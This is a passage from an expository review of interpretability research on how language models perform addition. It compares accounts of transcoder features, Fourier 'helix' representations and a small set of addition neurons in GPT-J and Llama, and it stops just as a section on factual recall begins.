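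One of the discrepancies is less serious than it seems. Goodfire was surprised that feature 425104 promotes 62 even when the start year is 90. Like a neuron's, a feature's combined effect on the logits has a fixed pattern that its activation can only scale, so the pattern cannot change with the start year. Hanna and colleagues saw greater-than emerge when they summed ten neurons, while Goodfire examined its features one at a time. Summing over features would have been a fairer comparison.

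Goodfire concluded that transcoders can find interpretable parts of a known mechanism, but that the picture is less clean than the original. It suggested that choosing features from several prompts might remove some of the distracting ones. I expect the choice of 1711 to matter a great deal, since a feature that responds only to 11 could not have appeared in a graph for 1732. Goodfire suspects that many similar features cover other narrow ranges of years. Because it chose the nine features by hand and did not intervene on them, the experiment does not measure how much of GPT-2's behaviour they account for.

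### From one prompt to every input

An attribution graph supported by interventions can show that a model uses a mechanism on a particular prompt, but not that it uses the same mechanism on other prompts, because every edge depends on which features are active. The graph omits inactive features, even when the answer depends on another feature having suppressed them. It also takes the attention patterns as given. If a model completes "Aunt" with "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, the graph traces the answer to that earlier "Sally" but does not explain why an attention head attended to it.

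For addition, Ameisen and colleagues also examined the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. Most of these weights are hard to interpret because millions of features share the residual stream and many have connections that never matter in practice. The researchers therefore kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. Almost no feature represented the complete answer before the last layers. The researchers describe the result as a "graph of heuristics", in which simple rules feed more precise ones.

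This is much better evidence about addition in general than the graph for 36 + 59. But it still describes the transcoder's weights, and the only interventions on plain addition that Ameisen and colleagues describe in detail are for 36 + 59. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, measured the effect of each ablation in the modular addition network over every possible input.

The transcoder may also compute the right outputs in a different way from the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a test that compares outputs cannot distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same outputs. In a simple example from *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. When one particular list made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed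 a feature that detected that list and produced its answer, although the original network did not treat the list specially. The sparsity penalty in training favours memorising the list because doing so takes one active feature instead of three. Olah describes these results as very preliminary.

Lookup features for addition could arise in the same way. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, and a transcoder could activate fewer features by giving common pairs their own, regardless of how the model computes the last digit. The interventions show that the model computes the last digit separately from the size of the sum, but they don't show whether it uses a lookup table to do so.

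The number of steps in a graph can also be misleading. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested these transcoders on a small network with a known mechanism and found that they can turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step calculations. Ameisen and colleagues compared how the original model and the corrected replacement respond to the same changes. The responses were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew over later layers.

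The number of features also depends on the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had more specialised features. Goodfire's narrow features for particular years might therefore be separate rules in GPT-2 Small, or fragments of one broader rule that a transcoder with fewer features would not have split.

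## Numbers represented as circles and a line

Some researchers examine many individual neurons or transcoder features and look for what they have in common. Others start from the vectors that represent numbers inside a model, look for one shape that fits them all, and test whether the model's answers depend on it. The mechanisms this second group finds look more like those in the modular addition networks than like a bag of heuristics.

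### Rough size and remainders in a fine-tuned GPT-2

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, mainly analysed GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Most of their evidence comes from a version they had fine-tuned (trained further) on addition questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". They kept both numbers to at most 260 so that every answer was one token. The fine-tuned model got 99.74% of unseen questions right.

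They used the logit lens to follow the model's leading answer from layer to layer. Between layers 20 and 30, that answer was rarely correct but often within 10 of the correct one. They then applied the lens to each layer's output separately. Some layers raised the logits of all numbers close to 108, while others raised the logits of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by some small number. MLP layer 33, for example, raised the logits of even numbers. Ameisen and colleagues later found a similar split between these two kinds of contribution in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

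Both kinds of contribution are waves across the possible answers. A wave with a period of 520 has a single broad peak, so it can only indicate the neighbourhood of the answer. When Zhou and colleagues kept only this wave, the model got the exact answer wrong about 96.5% of the time, but its guesses clustered around it. With only the wave of period 2, it got evenness right 99.59% of the time. The short periods that stood out were 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. (A wave of period 2.5 completes two turns in five numbers, so it also depends only on the remainder for 5.)

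To test whether the model needs these waves, they removed either the long ones (periods above about 10) or the short ones from what the layers write towards the logits. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors fit the proposed roles. Without long waves from the MLP layers, the model gave answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without short waves from the attention layers, its answers were off by less than 6.

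Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mostly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mostly work out remainders. The table supports the claim about size better than the claim about remainders. Removing the short waves from the MLP layers alone hurts performance very little, but removing them from both kinds of layer hurts it far more than removing them from attention alone, so the MLP layers supply remainders too. The test also doesn't show whether an attention layer works out a remainder itself or passes one on from an earlier MLP layer.

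The short waves seem to come from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from scratch, it had no such waves and reached 94.44% accuracy, with every answer within 2 of the correct one. GPT-2-small reached only 53.95% from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when they gave it the pretrained model's number embeddings and froze them. This fits Fu and colleagues' later finding that training on sums of single-token numbers does little to make a network learn remainders.

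The paper's evidence is weaker for models without fine-tuning. GPT-J and Phi-2 showed waves with the same short periods when given four worked examples. When a model got a sum wrong, the error was a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases for GPT-J, 73% for Phi-2, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But forgetting to carry a 1 also produces an error of 10 or 100, so these errors do not point specifically to waves.

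Fu and colleagues' criticism of inferences from waves alone also applies to this paper, whose four authors are all among them. The criticism does not undermine the experiments that removed waves. Fu and colleagues also found that probes recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

### The helix and how to test it

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, without fine-tuning, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. GPT-J did much worse in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, which used larger operands and prompts with no instructions, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark told the models to output only a number.

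They began with GPT-J's residual stream after its first layer, on the numbers 0 to 360. A Fourier transform showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The leading direction was close to a straight line for numbers up to 99, but jumped at 100, so three-digit numbers seem to have a separate representation. Earlier researchers had described numbers in language models either as a circle or as a line. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) lists both descriptions and reports a circular layout in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined them. They propose that the vector for a number a is

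h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

C is a matrix that assigns a direction in the residual stream to each of the nine functions in brackets. With one circle, the formula describes a helix, the shape of a spring, where the linear term gives the height. Here four circles share one linear term, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the result a generalised helix. The number 36, for example, sits at 0 degrees on the circle of period 2, at 72 degrees for period 5, at 216 degrees for period 10 and at 129.6 degrees for period 100. The number 46 has the same position on the first three circles and differs only on the fourth and on the line. (The sine at period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the nine functions do any work.)

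The researchers used some judgement in choosing the periods. They acknowledge that the peak at period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361. They chose period 100 partly because its peak was large and partly because people write numbers in base ten. The later interventions are therefore better evidence for these periods than the spectrum is.

To fit the helix, they used PCA to reduce the vectors at each layer to 100 dimensions, found the best C by linear regression, and converted the result back to the full residual stream. They then patched the fitted vector into the model instead of a real activation. For example, while the model processes 12 + 59, they would replace the vector at the token 12 with the formula's value for 36, then measure how far the logit of 95, the answer to 36 + 59, rises. If the formula has lost something the model needs, the logit should rise less than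 it does with the real vector for 36.

They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of prompts and compared the helix with three alternatives of about the same size: the circles without the linear term, the nine leading PCA components, and a polynomial in a of degree nine. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J:

| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
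| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, whole part | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real vector, while PCA recovers 73%. PCA keeps the directions that vary most, so the helix must be closer to what the model uses. The linear term adds little beyond the circles, probably because the circle of period 100 already encodes the size of a number below 100.

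The helix does worse than PCA on division, multiplication by 1.5 and x − a = 0. The last task only requires the model to repeat a, but the helix recovers only about two thirds of the effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number representations contain structure that the formula misses, and they make a firm claim only about addition.

Several checks strengthen that claim. The helix still beat PCA when fitted on 80% of the numbers and used to patch in the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Deleting the helix directions from GPT-J's residual stream did about as much damage as deleting the whole vector. The operand results also held in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B.

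### The Clock hypothesis in GPT-J

The representation resembles the one in Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network, so Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models add with a version of the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the proposed steps are:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
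3. MLP layers 14 to 18, with help from a few heads, turn them into the helix for a + b.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few heads convert that helix into logits.

To test the copying, they patched GPT-J's 448 heads and found that 20 of them achieved 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. They classified eleven of the 20 as writing the helices for a and b, which mostly influence later MLP layers, five as writing the helix for a + b straight to the logits, and four as doing both. With each head limited to its assigned role, the 20 kept almost 80% of their effect.

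The five heads that write the sum get it from earlier MLP layers. In Zhou and colleagues' GPT-2-XL, attention may also have passed on remainders that MLP layers had computed, although that is a different model and they had fine-tuned it.

The main evidence for the construction of the sum is how well the helix for a + b describes the last token. At some layers, its nine functions fit better than 27 PCA components. Its fit to the outputs of MLP layers 14 to 18 improves with depth, and these outputs act mainly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the fit worsens and more of each layer's effect goes directly to the logits.

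Kantamneni and Tegmark then looked at individual neurons. About 1% of them (4,587) were enough for the model to answer 80% of the prompts when they mean-ablated the rest. They modelled each neuron's preactivation, meaning its input before the activation function, as

N(a, b) = sum over t = a, b, a + b of [c_t × t + sum over T = 2, 5, 10, 100 of c_Tt × cos(2π(t − d_Tt)/T)]

The c's and d's are 27 constants fitted separately for each neuron. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real preactivations with these fits, they kept roughly 75% of the performance. Neurons before layer 19 depended mainly on the terms in a and b, while later neurons depended more on the terms in a + b. The fit was better for the neurons that mattered most.

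GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with it reading answers from circles. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. If each candidate's logit were an equally weighted sum of the four cosines in the Clock formula, the correct answer would score 4, numbers 10 away about 3.8, and immediate neighbours about 1.1. A number 100 away would also score 4, because all four periods divide 100, so only the linear term could distinguish 14 from 114.

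Errors of −10 were no more common when the last digits of a and b added up to 10 or more, which suggests that forgotten carries did not cause them. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the tendency toward answers that are too low to a general downward slope in the logits.

They also suggest that a model uses circles because even a very good line is too imprecise to separate neighbouring numbers, which circles with short periods separate easily. They fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers, with an R² of 0.997, and added by summing positions along it. This method got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, against more than 80% for GPT-J.

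### What the evidence shows about computation

The experiments show that GPT-J's answers depend on the helix at the operand tokens and that a helix for the sum describes the last token well, but not that the model gets from the operand helix to the sum helix by rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that MLP layers 14 to 18 use the angle-addition identities, but write that they could not isolate this step.

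The neuron fits do not show whether GPT-J multiplies waves in a and b. Apart from a rescaling, a neuron's preactivation is a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream, so if the stream contains helices for a and b, the preactivation has to be a sum of waves in a and b. Any multiplication happens afterwards, in the activation function. Nanda and colleagues could check that products such as cos(wa) cos(wb) reached the output with the right coefficients, but there is no equivalent check for GPT-J.

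We would also expect other procedures to produce a helix for the sum. The Pizza algorithm produces a point at the angle of a + b without adding angles. A lookup table for pairs of last digits could write its result onto the circle of period 10. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because training made a model encode remainders more clearly but its accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers. The collapse could come from either a failure to represent long numbers or the lack of a general rule.

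GPT-J is also one of the models in which Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics, and much of the disagreement may be about how to describe the same neurons. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave of period 100 in a + b, and the neuron fires only when the wave is above 0.9. It fires for 15 consecutive sums, which Nikankin and colleagues' procedure could label as a range, and again for the sums 100 higher. A neuron whose input is a wave of period 10 would seem to follow a rule about the last digit. The labels and the helix can therefore both be accurate for the same neuron.

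Kantamneni and Tegmark don't claim that the Clock is the whole explanation. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for a + b fits the last token less well than in the other two models, and Nikankin and colleagues had found neurons in Llama3-8B with activation patterns unlike those in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified algorithms, perhaps because each neuron in its MLP layers multiplies two signals. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Kantamneni writes that models probably combine several algorithms.

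*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) later measured how much of the answer Fourier features control. It used distributed alignment search, a training procedure that finds directions along which swapping activations between two prompts also swaps the answers. In Llama3.1-8B, the directions closest to Fourier features recovered 84% of the effect of the full set. In Gemma4-12B-it, the 11 closest of 22 directions recovered only 23%.

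This supports Fourier features in Llama more strongly than the helix fit did, but the tests differ because Juan and colleagues chose from directions that already controlled the answer. They take the Gemma result to mean that newer multimodal models spread numbers over more directions. Tokenization could also contribute, because Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time. When two answers had the same first digit, swapping 13 directions that barely affect the current digit changed the next digit to the expected one in 77.6% of cases, so the activations at that point also contain digits the model has yet to write.

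Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, object that Zhou and colleagues, like Kantamneni and Tegmark, focused on the geometry of numbers without showing how a model computes with it. They identify 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that they believe perform this computation.

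## One addition module in Llama, and how it fits the heuristics

If you ask Llama-3.1-8B which month is six months after August, it answers February. In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues reported that the model gets this answer by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 into February. Language models represent the twelve months as points on a circle, so the model could instead have started at August and gone halfway round, much as the Clock networks rotate one number by another. The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons in one MLP layer that the model also uses for plain sums such as 6 + 8.

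The test questions covered months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles, as well as plain sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. The model's mistakes already counted against rotation. If the model rotated around a circle, "four months after November" should be as easy as "four months after January", because a circle has no beginning. But the model got every month question right when the sum was at most 12, and only 55.0% when the answer wrapped past December. Wrapping also lowered accuracy from 100% to 60.6% on hours and from 95.2% to 64.9% on weekdays.

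### Distributed alignment search and the swap test

Causal abstraction is the claim that a simple program describes a network because interventions on both have matching effects. Here the program has three variables: the first input (August), the offset (six) and the answer. It is easy to change one variable in the program without changing the others, but in the network a variable's value may be spread over thousands of neurons, so researchers must first locate it.

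Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a small set of directions in the residual stream that behave like the variable. For the first input, it works as follows:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of directions, k.
2. Run the model on an original prompt, such as "two months after April", and on a second prompt, such as "six months after October".
3. Replace the original activation's components along the k directions with those from the second prompt, and leave everything else unchanged.
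4. Compare the model's answer with the program's. If the directions hold the first input, the model should now answer December, which is two months after October.
5. Adjust the directions, but never the model, to make the program's answer more probable, and repeat with other pairs.

The replacement in step 3 is

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

where h_o and h_c are the activations from the original and the second prompt, and the columns of R are the k directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If the residual stream had only two entries, with h_o = (3, 5) and h_c = (1, 9), and the only direction ran along the second entry, the result would be (3, 9). The real stream has 4,096 entries. Feucht and colleagues used up to 8 directions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition.

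They trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts per task and tested on 512 others, all of which the model answered correctly without intervention. The score is the share of test pairs in which the swap produces the program's answer. The table gives the best scores at the last token, in percent, just before and just after the MLP in layer 18:

| Task | First input (before) | Offset (before) | Answer (after) |
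|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

Before this MLP, researchers can change the month and the offset independently. After it, the score for the input month drops by about 80 points and the answer becomes easy to swap, so the MLP seems to combine the two inputs.

The evidence is weakest for plain addition, where swapping one of the two numbers works less than two thirds of the time. Feucht and colleagues describe these inputs as more "fused". The scores do not show whether the model has computed part of the sum before layer 18, or whether two numbers are harder to keep apart in the residual stream than a number and a month.

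Feucht and colleagues also looked for the circle of months. They found it at the month's own token across many layers, but at the last token it did not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, well after it became possible to swap the answer. They searched only the five directions of greatest variation, so they could have missed a fainter circle. Still, it would be odd for the model to rotate along a circle that is so hard to find at the place where the rotation should happen.

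### Moving a sum from one task to another

DAS searches for directions that make the model give the predicted answer, so a high score may partly reflect the search itself. The next experiment is less open to this objection, because Feucht and colleagues moved activations between tasks, which the training had not covered. They combined the answer directions of the two tasks and swapped the activations along all of them.

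Moving the activations for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model answer February, whatever the question was. At layer 18, this kind of swap gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks. For months, it worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without a swap. For months and weekdays, the model did not output the number itself.

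The reverse swap is more informative. Moving activations from "six months after August" into a plain sum should make the model answer 14 (8 + 6), and this worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Questions with the same answer but different sums produced different numbers. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but after the swap the model answered 3 in one case and 15 in the other. A model that had rotated around a circle of twelve months could not distinguish the two.

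The swap also revealed the correct sum for 63% of questions that the model gets wrong, such as "Twenty months after October." This question requires adding 10 + 20 = 30, then converting 30 to June. In those 63%, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model makes that conversion. Accuracy on months was 100% for sums up to 12, 68.1% for sums in the second cycle and 30.8% in the third. The model was also poor at explicit questions such as "What is (20 + 10) mod 12?", and did worse on them than on the month questions even when the sums were equally small. This looks more like remembered pairs, such as 14 and February, than division by 12, because examples of the larger sums should be rarer in ordinary text. If so, the model answers a month question with a general procedure followed by something closer to a lookup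 table, though nobody has tested this.

Feucht and colleagues call the weekday results messy and do not claim to know how the model numbers the days. After swaps from weekdays into plain sums, the model's answers were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. The steering experiments described below worked best when Saturday was treated as 0, which makes Monday 2. Because the researchers chose each numbering after seeing which one worked, the weekday swaps are weaker evidence than those for months and hours.

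### Circles for the sum

To find out how the model represents a sum n, Feucht and colleagues then trained two linear probes on plain sums for each period T from 1 to 150, one to predict sin(2πn/T) and the other cos(2πn/T). The probes worked best at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. The signal was more diffuse at longer periods, but they kept 50 and 100, partly because we count in tens. When they applied the same probes to questions about months, weekdays and hours, the activations formed circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, although the natural periods of these tasks are 12, 7 and 24.

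To test whether these circles affect the answer, they moved the activations around them. For example, "Four months after March" has the sum 7. To change the sum to 6, they measured the activation's distance r from the centre of each circle, then placed the activation at the angle for 6, 2π × 6/T, at a distance of α × r. The model should then answer June instead of July.

Averaged over prompts, this worked in all four tasks, but only with α = 10, which puts the activation ten times as far from the centre as it naturally is. Results varied a lot between prompts. Steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". A footnote in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's plain-language account of the study, acknowledges the exaggerated circles and calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

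The intervention on the circles needed α = 10, but swapping the answer directions found by DAS between prompts of the same task worked 85% to 98% of the time without any exaggeration. Either the DAS directions contain something that the circles leave out, or the probes found directions slightly different from the ones that later layers respond to. Juan and colleagues found that the directions closest to Fourier features recovered 84% of the effect in the same model, which suggests that the circles are not missing much.

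The circles do explain why some answers in the reverse swap were 100 too high. As in GPT-J's helix, every period divides 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on all six circles. After the swap from "six months after August", the model raised the probability of both 14 and 114, and occasionally gave the larger number the higher probability. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never computes the hundreds digit for months because the sums are always small.

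The model must represent the hundreds digit for plain sums, since it gets nearly all of them right up to 200. The DAS score for the answer, 96.6%, suggests that it does so in the same 16 directions. If a swap transferred only the position on the six circles and left the hundreds digit as it was, it would succeed only when both sums were on the same side of 100. That would happen about half the time, because about half of all sums of two numbers from 1 to 100 are above 100. The six circles also need only eleven directions (period 2 needs only one), so the other five could hold the hundreds digit. Feucht and colleagues do not conclude that the hundreds digit is in these 16 directions.

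The straight line in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix is one candidate for what separates 14 from 114. Another is a circle for the hundreds digit. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B have a separate circle for each decimal digit of a number, and that moving a digit five places round its circle often changed the number accordingly.

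### The 28 neurons

To find the neurons that write the sum, Feucht and colleagues took the part of each neuron's output vector that lies along the answer directions in layer 18 and divided its length by the length of the whole vector. Only a few neurons scored highly. With a threshold of 0.4, which the researchers chose by eye, there were 28 neurons for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. Apart from one hours neuron, all the neurons for the cyclic tasks were among the 28 for addition, which make up about 0.2% of the layer.

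The table shows the model's accuracy, in percent, after three changes to the MLP in layer 18. The rows for months, weekdays and hours use offsets within one cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 |

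Removing the other 99.8% of the layer's neurons lowers addition accuracy by 8 percentage points, while removing these 28 lowers it by 70. This is strong evidence that the layer contributes to addition mainly through these 28 neurons. It does not show that they can add on their own, because Feucht and colleagues left every other layer intact. The model still gets 24% of sums right without them, so other layers must supply part of the answer.

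With only the 28 neurons, the errors were mostly on sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues think the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods. For most alternative wordings of the questions, the 28 neurons preserved most of the accuracy. But on a question about the time of a flight, accuracy was only 39.5% for the unchanged model, 20.3% with only the 28 neurons, and 23.0% with those neurons removed.

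### Clusters and the parity pair

Feucht and colleagues plotted each neuron's average activation against the sum and saw waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron's output vector pointed along the circle with the same period as its activation. Grouping the neurons by the directions of their output vectors alone gave the same clusters. The two neurons with the clearest period of 100 mattered only for plain addition, the one task with sums above 72.

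The cluster for period 2 has two neurons. Neuron 10297 is active when an even and an odd number add to an odd sum, and neuron 1712 is active when two even numbers add to an even sum. Their output vectors point in almost the same direction, but neuron 1712's activation is always negative, so the two neurons push the answer in opposite directions. Setting both activations to zero moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

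This supports Kantamneni and Tegmark's suggestion that short periods keep neighbouring numbers apart. Neighbours are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of period 100, but 180 degrees apart on the circle of period 2.

### Working through 18 + 4

Take "four hours after 18:00", where the sum is 22. Each cluster has to add the two numbers only on its own circle. The table gives the angles in degrees, with full turns removed:

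| Period | Degrees per step | 18 | 4 | 18 + 4 | Sums at this angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 2, 4, 6, … |
| 5 | 72 | 216 | 288 | 144 | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, … |
| 10 | 36 | 288 | 144 | 72 | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
| 20 | 18 | 324 | 72 | 36 | 2, 22, 42, 62, … |

For this prompt, Feucht and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output vector by its activation and added up the vectors in each cluster. At all four periods, the total pointed towards the correct angle.

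The four circles still leave 2, 22, 42 and 62 as possible sums, which correspond to 02:00, 22:00, 18:00 and 14:00. The circle of period 50 would separate them, since it places 2 at 14 degrees and 22 at 158. But the neurons for periods 50 and 100 were close to zero on this prompt. Perhaps they are strongly active for a sum of 2, and their inactivity counts in favour of 22. Otherwise, the information must come from neurons below the threshold or from other layers. Feucht and colleagues do not discuss this gap.

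They do partly describe how a neuron combines two numbers. Each MLP neuron in Llama takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one of them (the gate) through a function that suppresses negative values, and multiplies the result by the other. In 17 of the 28 neurons in the hours task, one sum depends mainly on the hour and the other mainly on the offset. For example, neuron 8887's gate is active when the hour is a multiple of 5, and its other sum responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of 5.

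For period 5, the sum of the output vectors of the six neurons in this cluster gives the position on the circle. Six neurons are too few to have one for each of the 25 combinations of remainders. Viewed alone, though, neuron 8887 looks like the cell for 0 + 1 in a table of remainders. Ameisen and colleagues described their lookup features for the last digits of 36 + 59 as table cells of this kind.

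The Clock algorithm needs this multiplication to form products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), which Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. Its presence does not establish that Llama runs the Clock. On plain sums, all 28 neurons respond to both numbers through both channels, and nobody has checked whether their products add up according to the angle-addition identities. The experiments show that the clusters produce the right angle, but not which formula they use.

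### A rule and a circle for the same neuron

A neuron whose activation follows a wave of period 10 can fit one of Nikankin and colleagues' labels for the last digit, as with the helix in GPT-J. In Llama, such a neuron can also be part of a circle, because its output vector points at one angle on the circle.

Suppose three neurons have output vectors that point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on the circle of period 10. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the difference between its own angle and the angle of the sum, so the neurons are most active for sums that end in 0, 3 and 7 respectively, and would be labeled that way. A sum of 22 is at 72 degrees, which gives activations of 0.31, 0.67 and −0.98. Negative activations are possible because of the multiplication in Llama's MLP neurons. The three scaled vectors add up to a vector at exactly 72 degrees. Together the neurons can represent a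 last digit of 2, or any other last digit, even though none of them has the label "ends in 2".

Nikankin and colleagues' rules for results with a given remainder or last digit could therefore describe spokes. This reading is compatible with their paper, where they call the Fourier account "only a partial view" because many heuristics that rely on these features also take part in the calculation.

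Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the two studies chose their neurons and prompts:

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Feucht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Numbers | 0 to 300 | 1 to 100, and offsets of up to two cycles |
| Operators | +, −, ×, ÷ | + only, including months, weekdays and hours |
| Layers | MLPs from layer 16 on | MLP in layer 18 |
| How they chose neurons | 200 per layer with the largest effect on the answer | output vector lies along the answer directions (score above 0.4) |
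| Neurons | 3,200 per operator | 28 |
| How they described neurons | match of at least 0.6 with a rule | period of the activation and of the output vector |
| Prompts | correct answers only, to find the neurons | correct answers only, to find the directions |

The two studies also measure sufficiency differently. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the less important MLP neurons with their averages in every layer from 16 on. Feucht and colleagues set neurons to zero only in layer 18, so their smaller neuron count does not show that Nikankin and colleagues counted too many.

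### What is left to disagree about

Some of the disagreement is only about words. No experiment can settle whether six clusters that each find the sum's position on one circle are six heuristics or one algorithm. The same is true of short periods in general, because "the result ends in 3" and "a wave of period 10 that peaks at 3" predict nearly the same activations.

Long periods are different. Suppose a neuron's activation is a pure wave of period 100 in the sum, with a peak at 265. For numbers from 0 to 300, it peaks equally at 65, 165, 365, 465 and 565. Of the 906 pairs with one of these six sums, only 266 add up to 265. The rule "result from 250 to 280" would therefore match about 29% of the neuron's strongest prompts, far below Nikankin and colleagues' cut-off of 60%. Neither paper makes this calculation, but it implies that a neuron with such a narrow range label is not just a wave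 of period 100. Something must single out one peak, such as a linear term in the activation or an output vector that promotes only the numbers around 265, since the labelling procedure also takes the output vector into account. Plotting these neurons' raw activations at sums 100 apart would show which it is.

A second question is whether the neurons after layer 18 work out their own evidence from the two numbers or only convert a finished sum into logits. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of GPT-J, the late layers only convert, whereas Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics would each add evidence. The swaps in layer 18 favour conversion, because changing the sum there usually changes the answer to match, and separate evidence from the original numbers would favour the original answer. Researchers could test this by setting the 28 neurons to zero and checking whether late neurons with labels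 such as "result in the 250s" still respond to the same sums. If they do, the model has a second route to the answer, which could account for some of the 24% of sums that it still gets right.

Feucht and colleagues also tested only forward addition, so their evidence does not cover the other three operators. Subtraction is a natural next case to test, since subtracting a number on a circle means rotating the other way. Nikankin and colleagues' circuits for different operators share many neurons, so some of the 28 neurons may well take part in subtraction too. Multiplication is less promising, because Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix recovered much less of the effect for multiplication than for addition.

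Naganna and colleagues conclude that the neurons Llama-3-8B shares across bare sums, word problems and code consistently belong to the same rule families, although the exact labels can differ. Feucht and colleagues saw nearly the same periodic patterns for months, weekdays and hours. Researchers could compare rules and periods directly by sorting Naganna and colleagues' neurons by period. If the three kinds of problem agreed more closely on periods than they do on rule families, periods would better describe what these neurons have in common.

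## Factual recall and balanced parentheses

Addition follows a rule, and Llama-3.1-8B seems to have learned at least part of a procedure for it. Most facts follow no rule. Nothing in the name "Colosseum" implies that the building is in Italy, so a model that knows this must have stored it. Closing the parentheses in a line of code follows a rule even simpler than addition, since the number still needed is the number of opening parentheses minus the number of closing ones. In both tasks, researchers found the same pattern as in arithmetic, with many components that each favour the right answer along with several wrong ones.

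### From a name to an attribute

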